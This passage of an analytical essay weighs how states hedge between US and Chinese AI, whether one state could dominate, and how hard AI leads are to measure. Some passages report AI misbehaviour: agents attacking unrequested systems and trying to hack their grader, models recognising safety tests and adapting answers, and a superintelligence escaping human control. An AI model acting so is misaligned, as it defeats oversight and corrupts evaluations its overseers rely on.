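Späth concludes that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure every layer, however much it spends. Other states must choose a form of what he calls managed dependency by deciding which layers to secure, which to concede, and to whom. Even the two exceptions are only partial, since the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Chinese minerals, and China has struggled to replace ASML's best machines. Two RAND researchers, Ahmed and Chorev (2026), likewise expect the leading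 powers to remain dependent on others in their book chapter *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and count this among the obstacles to turning an AI advantage into geopolitical dominance.

A government's bargaining power varies across the layers of the AI supply chain. It can make several cloud companies compete for its business, but if only one company makes a machine it needs, it must accept that company's terms or go without.

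Douglas Rediker argues in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) that middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice collectively, although none can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. According to *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026), a digest of the essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, he wants to keep dependence from becoming subordination, which he judges more by whether a country still has an alternative than by how much of its technology it makes at home. By this standard, a country could run its hospitals on an American model without being subordinate, provided it could switch to another before patients suffered.

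Rediker proposes keeping alternatives in a few critical layers and accepting dependence in the rest. European Union governments, which buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, could help by promising new suppliers their first large orders. Drawing on India and the United Arab Emirates, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) similarly concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

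These writers disagree about how bad dependence is. Späth, who is fairly optimistic, thinks that the United States and China are in a race where coming second is a serious loss, but that other states can get most of what they want, including battlefield targeting and factory automation, without building a frontier model. Ahmed and Chorev warn that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks there is a decent chance that at least some uses will require the very best AI, so a responsible middle power should not give up access to it.

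How freely middle powers can choose an AI supplier depends on how good their AI has to be. An older model may be adequate for processing tax returns but a poor defence against hackers using the newest one. Middle powers have a real choice if most of their important tasks are like processing tax returns, but they will need whoever is ahead if most are like network defence.

### Why states hedge instead of choosing

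A government that is unsure which kind of task will matter more has a reason to keep both suppliers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists hedging among four options, alongside specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing resources with other countries, and aligning with one superpower. One of its examples of hedging is Japan, which uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services while investing in Japanese-language models. This spreads Japan's risks but is not hedging between rival powers, because the foreign technology in the example is American.

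Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, argues that Southeast Asian countries would be better off caught uncomfortably between the US and Chinese technology ecosystems than aligned exclusively with one. He thinks exclusive alignment would be dangerous and leave them fewer options.

Open-weight models make it easier to leave a supplier, since nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights under the permissive MIT licence, as ORF Middle East notes. Users can also adapt such models to their own needs. Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, gives the example of researchers in Montreal who trained a version of the Chinese model Qwen on 20 African languages. He sees open weights as China's pitch to the rest of the world that countries can build their own systems on Chinese models, on terms no American president can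 change. Open models are also available from other countries, such as Apertus, which Switzerland released in 2025.

Other ties are harder to break. A downloaded model still needs chips. A cloud contract becomes harder to leave each year, as an agency's data, software and staff training come to fit one company's products. Security guarantees are the hardest to replace, since a government that relies on American troops cannot replace them with software. A country might therefore hedge in some layers but not others, for instance by running a Chinese model on American chips while relying on American military protection.

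Hedging has its own drawbacks. Chatham House warns that making American, Chinese and European technology work together takes considerable expertise, and that using all three may arouse suspicion in all three places, particularly when defence is involved.

### When hedging pays

Suppose a government values membership of the American bloc at 10 and ties with both blocs at 12. If the United States expels it for dealing with China, it keeps only its Chinese ties, which are worth 5. (All the numbers are invented.) If the chance of expulsion is *p*, the average value of hedging is

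12(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 12 − 7*p*.

This is more than 10 as long as *p* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. The government stands to gain 2 by hedging and to lose 5 if the United States expels it, so even a moderate risk of expulsion is enough to deter it from hedging.

Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | Hedging pays while the chance of expulsion is below |
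|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Better open-weight models raise the value of the Chinese ties alone from 5 to 8 | 50% |
| The United States offers exclusive members more, raising their benefit from 10 to 11 | 14% |
| Running two sets of technology costs 1, whether or not expulsion follows | 14% |

Suppose the United States demands that members use no Chinese AI, which raises a hedging country's chance of expulsion from 10 percent to 40 percent. The value of hedging falls from 11.3 to 9.2, so the government commits to the American bloc. But if better open-weight models had raised the value of its fallback to 8, hedging would still be worth 10.4, and the government would ignore the demand. Good alternatives therefore help a country resist pressure to choose a bloc, even if it never has to rely on them.

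In 2025, Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* described the United States as signalling that it wanted countries to choose urgently between American and Chinese technology. Such a demand works only if governments believe the United States would cut off countries that refuse. Washington might hesitate to do so, because it would cost American companies sales and leave China as the excluded country's main supplier. It could also limit the demand to the technologies it cares about most, such as advanced chips or military networks, and let its partners hedge on the rest.

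The calculation assumes that the government cares only about the average result. A government that could not tolerate ending up with 5, perhaps because its army relied on American systems, would commit even if the risk of expulsion were much lower.

### Bandwagoning, or balancing against someone else?

Much of the alignment with the United States may have nothing to do with its lead in AI. Japan and South Korea were American allies long before anybody built a frontier model, so their purchases of American chips are not evidence of bandwagoning. In *Alliances in a Unipolar World*, Walt (2008) expected bandwagoning to remain rare even with only one superpower. He expected weaker states to ally with the superpower in order to use its strength against dangers closer to home. In Boston Review's *In the National Interest* (2005), he had already advised the United States to promote such "regional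 balancing with us" and to discourage balancing against itself.

Zachary Selden found much the same pattern in the period from 2001 to 2009. American foreign policy was unpopular, yet many states strengthened their security cooperation with the United States, largely because they worried about the growing power of Russia and China.

The objection holds for many allies and considerably shortens the list of likely bandwagoners. But it does not support the prediction that states will balance against the leader in AI, because these allies are strengthening the leader whatever their motive. It also does not explain the United Arab Emirates, which has little reason to fear a Chinese invasion but became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data centre project. According to Chatham House, the UAE used its capital, energy and location to obtain infrastructure and access to advanced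 models. This looks a lot like joining for gain.

A Chinese lead in AI would help show why countries align with the United States. Those that do so out of fear of China would align with it more closely, while those attracted by the best technology would start moving towards Beijing.

### Would coercion bring balancing back?

A leader that exploits its partners' dependence might frighten them into resisting. Schweller argues that Napoleon made this mistake. Russia, Prussia, Spain and Austria had tried to bandwagon with France, and the coalition that defeated him would not have formed if he had not attacked allies and neutrals.

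AI suppliers can cut off access suddenly. In June 2026, according to Huxiu, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to block people who were not US citizens from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users until the government lifted the restriction. Rohozinski argues that every tightening of American chip controls strengthens the case for DeepSeek.

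However, coercion gives governments a motive to balance but not the means, so fear of it would mostly lead them to hedge more. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will seek assured access to foreign models while building cheaper domestic or open-source capacity in case they lose that access. This capacity may also deter suppliers from cutting them off.

The earlier example also supports this. Suppose that even an exclusive American partner has a 10 percent chance of losing access, which would leave it with a value of only 2 because it had prepared no alternative. Alignment is then worth 9.2 on average instead of 10, and hedging is the better choice as long as the chance of expulsion is below 40 percent, up from 29.

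Some of this hedging, such as paying extra for a reserve of chips, would also be internal balancing, but too small to do much to offset the American lead. Chatham House, for instance, puts the European Union's planned €20 billion investment in computing infrastructure at only about 5 percent of Stargate's $500 billion.

Governments may also start to fear losing access to frontier AI too late. Few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depend on it yet, so losing access today would do limited damage. Their incentive to prepare alternatives is therefore weakest now, when doing so is cheapest.

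### How long can hedging last?

Hedging might only be a step towards choosing a side. The United States and China are organising rival groupings, Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, and experts cited in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think countries may be losing the chance to choose freely between the two powers. A Chinese academic quoted in Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* expects middle powers to end up choosing between American and Chinese technology, and urges Beijing to make its products indispensable to them. Some countries might never deliberately choose, but become tied to their first supplier because they can no longer afford to replace it.

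Many states have hedged between great powers for decades. Competition between the powers gives these states some leverage, because each power has a reason to improve its offer while a state might still choose the other. Kazakhstan benefits from both American and Chinese investment, although Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes it as being in a "very precarious spot".

This leverage depends on both blocs having something worthwhile to offer. If the United States pulled so far ahead that Chinese ties added only 0.5 to the value of American membership, and an expelled country was still left with 5, hedging would be better than committing only if the chance of expulsion was below about 9 percent. Many governments that now deal with both powers would then have good reason to commit to the United States.

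## The case for lasting dominance by one state

If one state pulled far enough ahead in AI, the balance of power might no longer depend on whether the others aligned, hedged or resisted. The leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). Such an advantage goes further than hegemony, because a hegemon that no one can check today might still decline later.

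Some writers argue that AI dominance is possible, some that it is likely, and some that it would be good. Bostrom argued mainly that it is possible, depending on how quickly AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to something far greater in days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before any competitor reached the same stage. If this took years, several projects might go through it at the same time, and perhaps none would dominate.

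Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks whoever reaches superintelligence first will probably gain a decisive advantage. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

Others argue mainly that American superiority is desirable. Hal Brands writes in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), which he edited, that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage" (quoted in Alnajar's review of the book). Bill Drexel, in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), wants the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" over China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more guarded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants AI companies to slow down without sacrificing the American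 lead, but he does not call for the United States to dominate the world.

### How a small lead could widen

The argument that dominance is likely depends on AI speeding up its own development. In Rendall and colleagues' account, AI systems could help engineers build better AI systems, design better chips and produce more of them, and the results could attract investment that pays for the next round. Amodei writes that this has begun across the industry, and that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. Segal cautions that superintelligence is still not guaranteed, since further progress may need different types of models and could encounter unexpected bottlenecks.

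Faster progress makes the same lead in time worth more. Suppose two countries follow the same path, but one is six months behind. If research capacity doubles every *d* months, the leader's capacity is

2^(6/*d*)

times the follower's. When capacity doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If AI research accelerates until capacity doubles every month, the factor becomes 64. The follower is still only six months behind, but six months now covers an enormous difference in ability.

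AI could also speed up growth in the wider economy. A country normally has to wait about twenty years for a new worker to grow up, but AI that can do people's jobs would let it add workers by building data centres, and what those AI workers produced could pay for more data centres. The country that did this first would grow faster than the rest.

The American and Chinese economies are roughly 30 and 20 trillion dollars. If the larger one used AI to grow at 10 percent a year while the smaller one grew at 3 percent, they would reach about 202 and 36 trillion dollars after 20 years, and the ratio between them would rise from 1.5 to about 5.6. After *t* years, the ratio would be the starting ratio multiplied by (1.10/1.03)^*t*.

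The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 to 1 |
| The economies start out equal | 3.7 to 1 |
| The smaller economy grows at 7 percent instead of 3 | 2.6 to 1 |
| The smaller economy also reaches 10 percent growth after five years | 2.1 to 1 |

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the difference in growth lasts for 20 years, and less on the larger economy's head start. If the follower learns to use the same technology after five years, the leader stays ahead, but its lead stops growing.

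So anyone who expects lasting dominance has to explain what would hold back the follower's growth for so long. The leader might keep its best models private, or deny the follower the chips to run its own. Mark Leonard, a contributor to Brands's book, instead expects AI to become a commodity and any first-mover advantage to disappear.

The 10 percent growth rate is also uncertain, since no economy at the technological frontier has ever grown that fast for 20 years. However, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics such as James Fearon reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. A country with superhuman researchers could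 therefore still wait years for its factories to catch up.

### When balancing costs too much to try

In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that a state's widening lead gives others more reason to balance against it only up to a certain threshold. Beyond that, further gains make balancing less likely, because resistance is too burdensome and too unlikely to succeed.

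The two economies above show how the cost of matching the leader's military spending could rise. Suppose the larger economy spends 4 percent of its income on military power. When it is 1.5 times the size of its rival, the rival can match it by spending 6 percent of its own income. At 5.6 times, the rival would have to spend about 22 percent every year. The leader could also choose to increase this burden, since the rival would have to spend another 5.6 percentage points to match each point the leader added.

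A coalition could share the burden of balancing, but the first state to act would risk angering the leading state without knowing whether others would follow. If states worry most about nearby threats, as Walt expected, China's attempts to offset American power could also push Japan and India closer to the United States.

The threshold is hard to locate in advance. If the only sign that a state has passed it is that nobody balances, the argument cannot be proved wrong, and Walt's theory of threats has the same circularity. Matching budgets is also a demanding standard, because a state with a secure nuclear arsenal might deter the leader at a fraction of the cost, unless AI could defeat that arsenal.

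The record since the Cold War fits poorly with the idea that one state's dominance would last. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead was already too large for others to challenge. China has since become a serious competitor, largely by growing richer, which it had good reason to do whether or not it wanted to offset American power. Brooks and Wohlforth maintained in 2023 that the world was still unipolar, though less so than before. Even if they are right, their argument explains only why other states would not try to bring the leader down. For those states not to catch up, the leader's advantage in growth would also have to last.

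### Could the leader afford it?

The lead might also become too expensive to maintain, as the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026 (translated in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文*, 2026). They write that empires rarely fall to a challenger alone. More often, holding on to their possessions exhausts their money, the consent of their subjects or the loyalty of their elites. After the Second World War, Britain's debts forced it to sell imperial assets while it was building a welfare state. The outcome between the United States and China may therefore depend on who can finance the race rather than on who reaches AGI first.

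Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe a trilemma in which a great power can have two of technological leadership, global strategic commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to have all three. The United States already spends more on interest than on defence, about $881 billion against $874 billion in 2024. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that one limit on the AI race is whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years.

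Andrew Watt replies that this confuses money with real resources. He argues that debts in a country's own currency call for careful policy but are not a crushing burden on a government that issues it. This is a good answer to the comparison with post-war Britain, which owed a great deal abroad. His argument doesn't apply to shortages of electricity or engineers, because a central bank can't create those.

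Faster growth would also make the debt easier to carry. If a government's debt stayed the same while the economy grew at 10 percent a year, the debt would halve relative to the economy in a little over seven years. But the government has to spend the money before the growth arrives. Debt is therefore most dangerous to the leading state if AI proves very expensive and only moderately useful, and in that case AI would probably not have brought lasting dominance anyway.

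Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt's essay may do more damage to the case for a single dominant state by describing two AI empires, each strong where the other is weak. The United States has the best chips and models but lacks minerals and has an ageing grid, while China has plenty of electricity and manufacturing but not the most advanced chips. If so, neither has an obvious route to dominating the other.

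### What experts expect by 2035

Foreign policy experts are split on whether the ability to build frontier models will stay in a few hands. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reported the views of more than 350 people from around the world with knowledge of AI, security studies, governance, civil society or law. Each predicted, on scales from 0 to 100, how concentrated frontier capabilities would be in 2035 and how coherent AI governance would be. They also said how certain events would change their predictions.

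Forty-six percent of respondents expected capabilities to remain concentrated, while 54 percent expected them to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10 percent took a middle position, with a score between 40 and 60. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that respondents may have disagreed about whether models will keep improving with scale, or may have understood the spread of frontier AI differently.

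The survey defined concentration as two or three actors capable of developing frontier models, so neither result is a forecast of one state's dominance. Someone would count as expecting concentration whether they expected the United States and China to remain closely matched or three American companies to leave everyone else behind, and only the second outcome would be anything like American dominance.

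The experts agreed much more about governance. More than 80 percent scored coherence below 50, and the median was 29. Together, the answers to the two questions imply that at least a quarter of respondents expect both concentrated capabilities and fragmented governance. They evidently do not think that having only a few states or companies at the frontier would be enough to produce shared rules.

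Their answers about possible events are also relevant to balancing. More than 65 percent thought a computing coalition of countries in the Global South would spread frontier capabilities, and as many thought a major open-source frontier release would. Fifty-three percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would instead concentrate capabilities, perhaps because both governments would invest more and guard their advances more closely. Forty-three percent thought even a binding international treaty would concentrate them, possibly because they were thinking of the agreements that limited how many countries could have nuclear weapons.

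### Would a dominant state supply order?

Some theorists think that if one state came to dominate, others would benefit. According to hegemonic stability theory, an open and orderly international economy depends on a dominant state that is able and willing to maintain it. The theory builds on *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long partly because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his view, a stabiliser had to keep its market open to other countries' goods, lend steadily when private lenders pulled back, and provide cash in a panic.

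The theory avoids the collective goods problem that Walt saw in balancing, because a dominant state is so large that it gains enough from a stable system to justify maintaining it alone. In AI, such a state might test dangerous models, watch for attempts to design biological weapons, and guarantee other countries access to computing power in an emergency. Smaller states might accept its position because they could not get these things more cheaply elsewhere.

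Drexel, like Organski, fears parity more than a wide lead. He sees little prospect of meaningful cooperation between the United States and China, so he thinks even near-equal capabilities would probably set off a race to the bottom in norms on matters such as automated warfare and human genetic engineering. Brands similarly warns that Cold War ideas of stability "conceal strategic traps".

The main weakness in this case is that a dominant state may not use its strength to benefit others. In Kindleberger's own example, the United States was strong enough by the 1930s to stabilise the world economy, but it did not do so. A dominant AI power could likewise keep the benefits to itself or charge other states heavily for them. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can also maintain cooperation without a dominant power, since institutions make it easier to check that promises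 are kept and to punish cheating.

Another problem with resting stability on American advantage is that the advantage has to last. Alnajar notes that Brands's concluding chapter describes first movers as "eventually overtaken". Brands applies this to the leads of America's rivals but not to the American lead on which he thinks stability depends.

### Fear of an unchecked leader

Other states may see great danger in what the leader calls order. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a passage in which Amodei warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because it would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. A Chinese official could say much the same about an American lead. Both fears are reasonable if AI makes the leader that powerful, but if it doesn't, the case for staying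 ahead whatever the consequences is weaker.

Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. An expert quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's claims about China "hostile" and "groundless". These reactions are weak evidence of fear, since China's government would object to export controls even if it were not afraid. The article's charge that Anthropic has commercial motives is not absurd, because the controls would hold back the company's Chinese competitors.

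One answer is that fear will not matter once the gap is wide enough, because frightened states will be unable to act on it. This may be true after the leader has passed Brooks and Wohlforth's threshold, but other states could still act before then. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, which might tempt it to sabotage the American effort. The answer also fits badly with hegemonic stability theory, in which smaller states accept the leader because they gain from its leadership. States that obeyed only because they were too weak to resist would presumably stop obeying once they grew stronger.

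A leading state could instead try to make its power less frightening. In the last step of Amodei's plan, democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also welcomes a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. However, he wants to keep the export controls, so China would be cooperating with a country that was trying to hold it back.

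Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules and norms for AI. This argument gives other democracies a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. It does not reassure China, and it may do little to reassure allies who have already lost access to American models overnight.

### Who would control the AI?

The country that won the race might not end up in charge. Rendall and colleagues accept that a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy of states, but they argue that if a superintelligence escaped human control, it could take the top position itself, leaving no state dominant. This danger is greatest where AI brings the most power, because a system that could defeat every rival army could presumably also overpower the government that built it.

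Amodei takes this seriously, pointing to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

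Bauschard sees a contradiction between Amodei's writing on safety, which describes systems that might escape their makers, and his writing on China, which imagines the same sort of systems staying under the Chinese state's control. Amodei does not ignore the possibility that China would lose control, since he says that Chinese projects will run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Yet the incident that alarmed him happened at an American company, and he admits that similar, less severe ones have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents make it hard to be confident that an American victory would leave Americans in control.

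Drexel replies that the race is already under way and that no feasible alternative is better. He thinks China's safety culture is so poor that outcompeting China may do more for safety than limited agreements with it. This might justify staying ahead of China, but it does not show that the United States could control the AI it built.

Another reply is that safety measures would slow the United States too little to endanger its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A 2 percent loss would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold. This is a strong argument against the claim that any regulation means losing to China, but it does not apply to a substantial slowdown by the United States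 alone, which would shrink the lead far more.

Amodei wants a slowdown because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. Slowing down by a year would therefore require either China's cooperation or a longer lead. Anthropic hopes for a longer lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes one of the company's two scenarios for 2028, in which tighter controls on chips, cloud access and the copying of American models give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

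But the United States could not use the same months of its lead for both safety and dominance. If it were 18 months ahead and spent 12 months on safety, it would have only 6 left in which to dominate other states. The lead that makes Amodei's slowdown possible is therefore different from the lead Aschenbrenner thinks would be decisive, even if both begin with the same export controls.

Amodei's November essay moves further from lasting dominance by proposing speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the development of its successors. That process would turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. China could catch up if only the United States slowed it down, but if both countries did, a six-month lead would remain closer to the factor of 1.4 in the earlier example than to 64.

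## Can states tell who is ahead?

China could more easily judge a proposed slowdown, or decide how much to spend on catching up, if it knew how far ahead the United States was. Balance-of-power theory mostly assumes that states have such knowledge. A state that wants to balance has to work out who is strongest, by how much, and whether the gap is growing. The coalition in the earlier example knew that matching the leader would take 60 units of computing power. Without that figure, country A could not have known whether it needed partners.

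AI is harder to measure than an army or a fleet. Rendall and colleagues write that it "escapes easy counting", and they consider existing assessments of its capabilities imprecise and often wrong. A better training method can produce far more capability from the same chips, and satellite photographs would not show the change.

### Measures that disagree

Analysts usually compare countries by their models, computing power, private investment, researchers or use of AI. In the table below, the figures for models, computing power, researchers and American investment come from Segal. The figure for Chinese investment comes from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The last row comes from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which estimated how many working-age people used AI tools in the second half of 2025.

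| Measure | Figures | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2024 | United States 40, China 15, Europe 3 | United States, by 2.7 to 1 over China |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | United States about 75%, China 15% | United States, by 5 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | United States $109 billion, China $9 billion | United States, by 12 to 1 |
| Top-tier researchers, by where they trained | China close to 50% | China |
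| Working-age people who use AI, late 2025 | United Arab Emirates 64%, Singapore 61%, United States 28% | United Arab Emirates, with the United States 24th |

So the American lead over China could be twelvefold, fivefold, less than threefold or nonexistent. Each figure also has its own faults.

Private investment is probably the worst guide to national strength. It leaves out state funding, which matters more in China, and whatever large companies spend from their own profits. Investment figures also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending that grows fourfold a year grows eightfold in eighteen months, which is roughly the age of the figures for chip clusters.

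A country's share of the world's compute is a better measure of what it could do than of what it is doing. The world's AI chips now have about as much computing power as 20 million Nvidia H100s, and the research group Epoch AI finds that frontier developers use less than half of it. Many developers also rent their chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. If a Chinese company rents chips in a third country, a count by location will not include them in China's share.

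How a country divides its chips also matters, because a fivefold lead in national compute need not give its largest project a fivefold lead. If five American companies split 75 percent of the world's compute equally, and China put its 15 percent into a single project, that project would have as much compute as any of the American ones. Neither country allocates its chips this way.

Segal reports that China trains close to half of the top researchers while the United States attracts the most talented ones. Which country leads in talent therefore depends on where these researchers would choose, or be able, to work if relations worsened.

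The usage figures count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who runs AI agents all day. They show almost nothing about armed forces, and Microsoft probably sees less of the activity on Chinese services than on American ones.

Test scores come closest to measuring what models can do, but they capture only part of the competition. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policies have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Scores also go out of date. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before.

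### What companies keep to themselves

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed scores for unreleased models, which public rankings miss and outsiders rarely see. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the figures in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. Three unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November.

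The best unreleased model was therefore 6.9 points ahead of the best public one. Only 3 points separated Fable 5.2 from OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even that gap is uncertain, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that is stronger than Astra.

A Chinese official who compared released models would therefore underestimate American AI. An American official could make the same mistake about China, whose companies may also hold models back. The real gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models.

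More disclosure would help only if outsiders knew how to interpret it. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, with lower being better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). o3's higher score came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error after pretraining.

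Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on AI development based partly on loss and listed the difficulty of comparing laboratories as one of the proposal's problems.

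Outsiders have also misjudged how much compute the models need. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who thinks outsiders generally overestimate the figure and laboratories keep it secret for competitive reasons. In response, Vladimir Nesov halved an estimate of the compute behind the Claude Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic had earlier corrected a similar mistake by telling a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model (Willison, 2025).

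This kind of error can mislead a rival about why it is behind. If Chinese analysts think a model took four times as much compute as it did, they will attribute its quality to chips rather than to better methods. China could then obtain all the chips it thought it needed and still not catch up. The chips would help, since Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but they would not be enough.

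Estimates of Chinese spending have wide margins of error as well. To estimate a training run's cost from its number of operations, Epoch AI has to assume what fraction of a chip's top speed the developer achieved, and it uses a range of 15 to 35 percent. For a run of 10^25 operations on the chips it assumes, that range gives 8 million to 19 million hours of chip time, which would cost $16 million to $37 million at a hypothetical $2 an hour.

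Models may also behave differently when tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Fable 5.2 scored highest for such awareness among four recent Claude models that Anthropic audited. This evidence concerns how safely models behave and does not show that they conceal abilities. But a government examining a rival's model will want to know what the model would refuse to do as well as what it can do, and tests are now a less reliable guide to what it would refuse.

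A government whose spies stole a rival's model could test it directly, but even people inside a laboratory may not know how fast the laboratory is improving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. A government that stole all of this evidence could therefore still be unsure how fast a rival's lead was growing.

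### How a disagreement about strength can cause war

James Fearon gave the standard account of how such uncertainty can lead to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find it. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. (Another is the commitment problem that power transition theorists see in a rising state's promises.)

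Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them. State A puts its own chance of winning a war at 0.7, and state B puts its own at 0.6. They cannot both be right, since the two chances should add up to 1. Each state would also lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. State A therefore expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and state B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Neither will accept less than it expects from war, and these amounts add up to 1.1, so no division of the 1 satisfies both.

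If *p* is a side's estimate of its own chance of winning and *c* is its cost of war, a peaceful division exists only when

*p*A + *p*B − 1 ≤ *c*A + *c*B.

The left side is the amount by which the two estimates are jointly too optimistic, here 0.3, while the costs of war total only 0.2. If state B learned that A was right and lowered its own estimate to 0.3, it would settle for 0.2. A would still want 0.6, which would leave 0.2 for them to divide.

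State A could try telling B the truth, but B has little reason to believe it, because A would gain by claiming 0.7 whatever its real chance was. Proving the claim can also weaken A's position. In Fearon's example, Japan could not have shown the Russians why it expected to do well in the war of 1904 without giving away its plans. AI creates the same problem in cyberwarfare, since a state that demonstrates a way into its rival's networks gives the rival a chance to close it. Rendall and colleagues add that a side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its chances and not find out until the fighting began.

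Uncertainty does not always have this effect. In Fearon's argument, war results from both states being optimistic about their chances. If both instead put their chances at 0.4, each would accept 0.3 and they could settle easily. They might also build up their forces out of fear, which is closer to what balance-of-power theory expects.

States are also more likely to reach a settlement when war would be very destructive. If each side expected losses worth half of the stake, even two states that were both certain of victory could agree on an equal split. Private information about AI is therefore less likely to cause a war between nuclear powers, unless one of them comes to believe that AI would let it fight such a war with little damage to itself.

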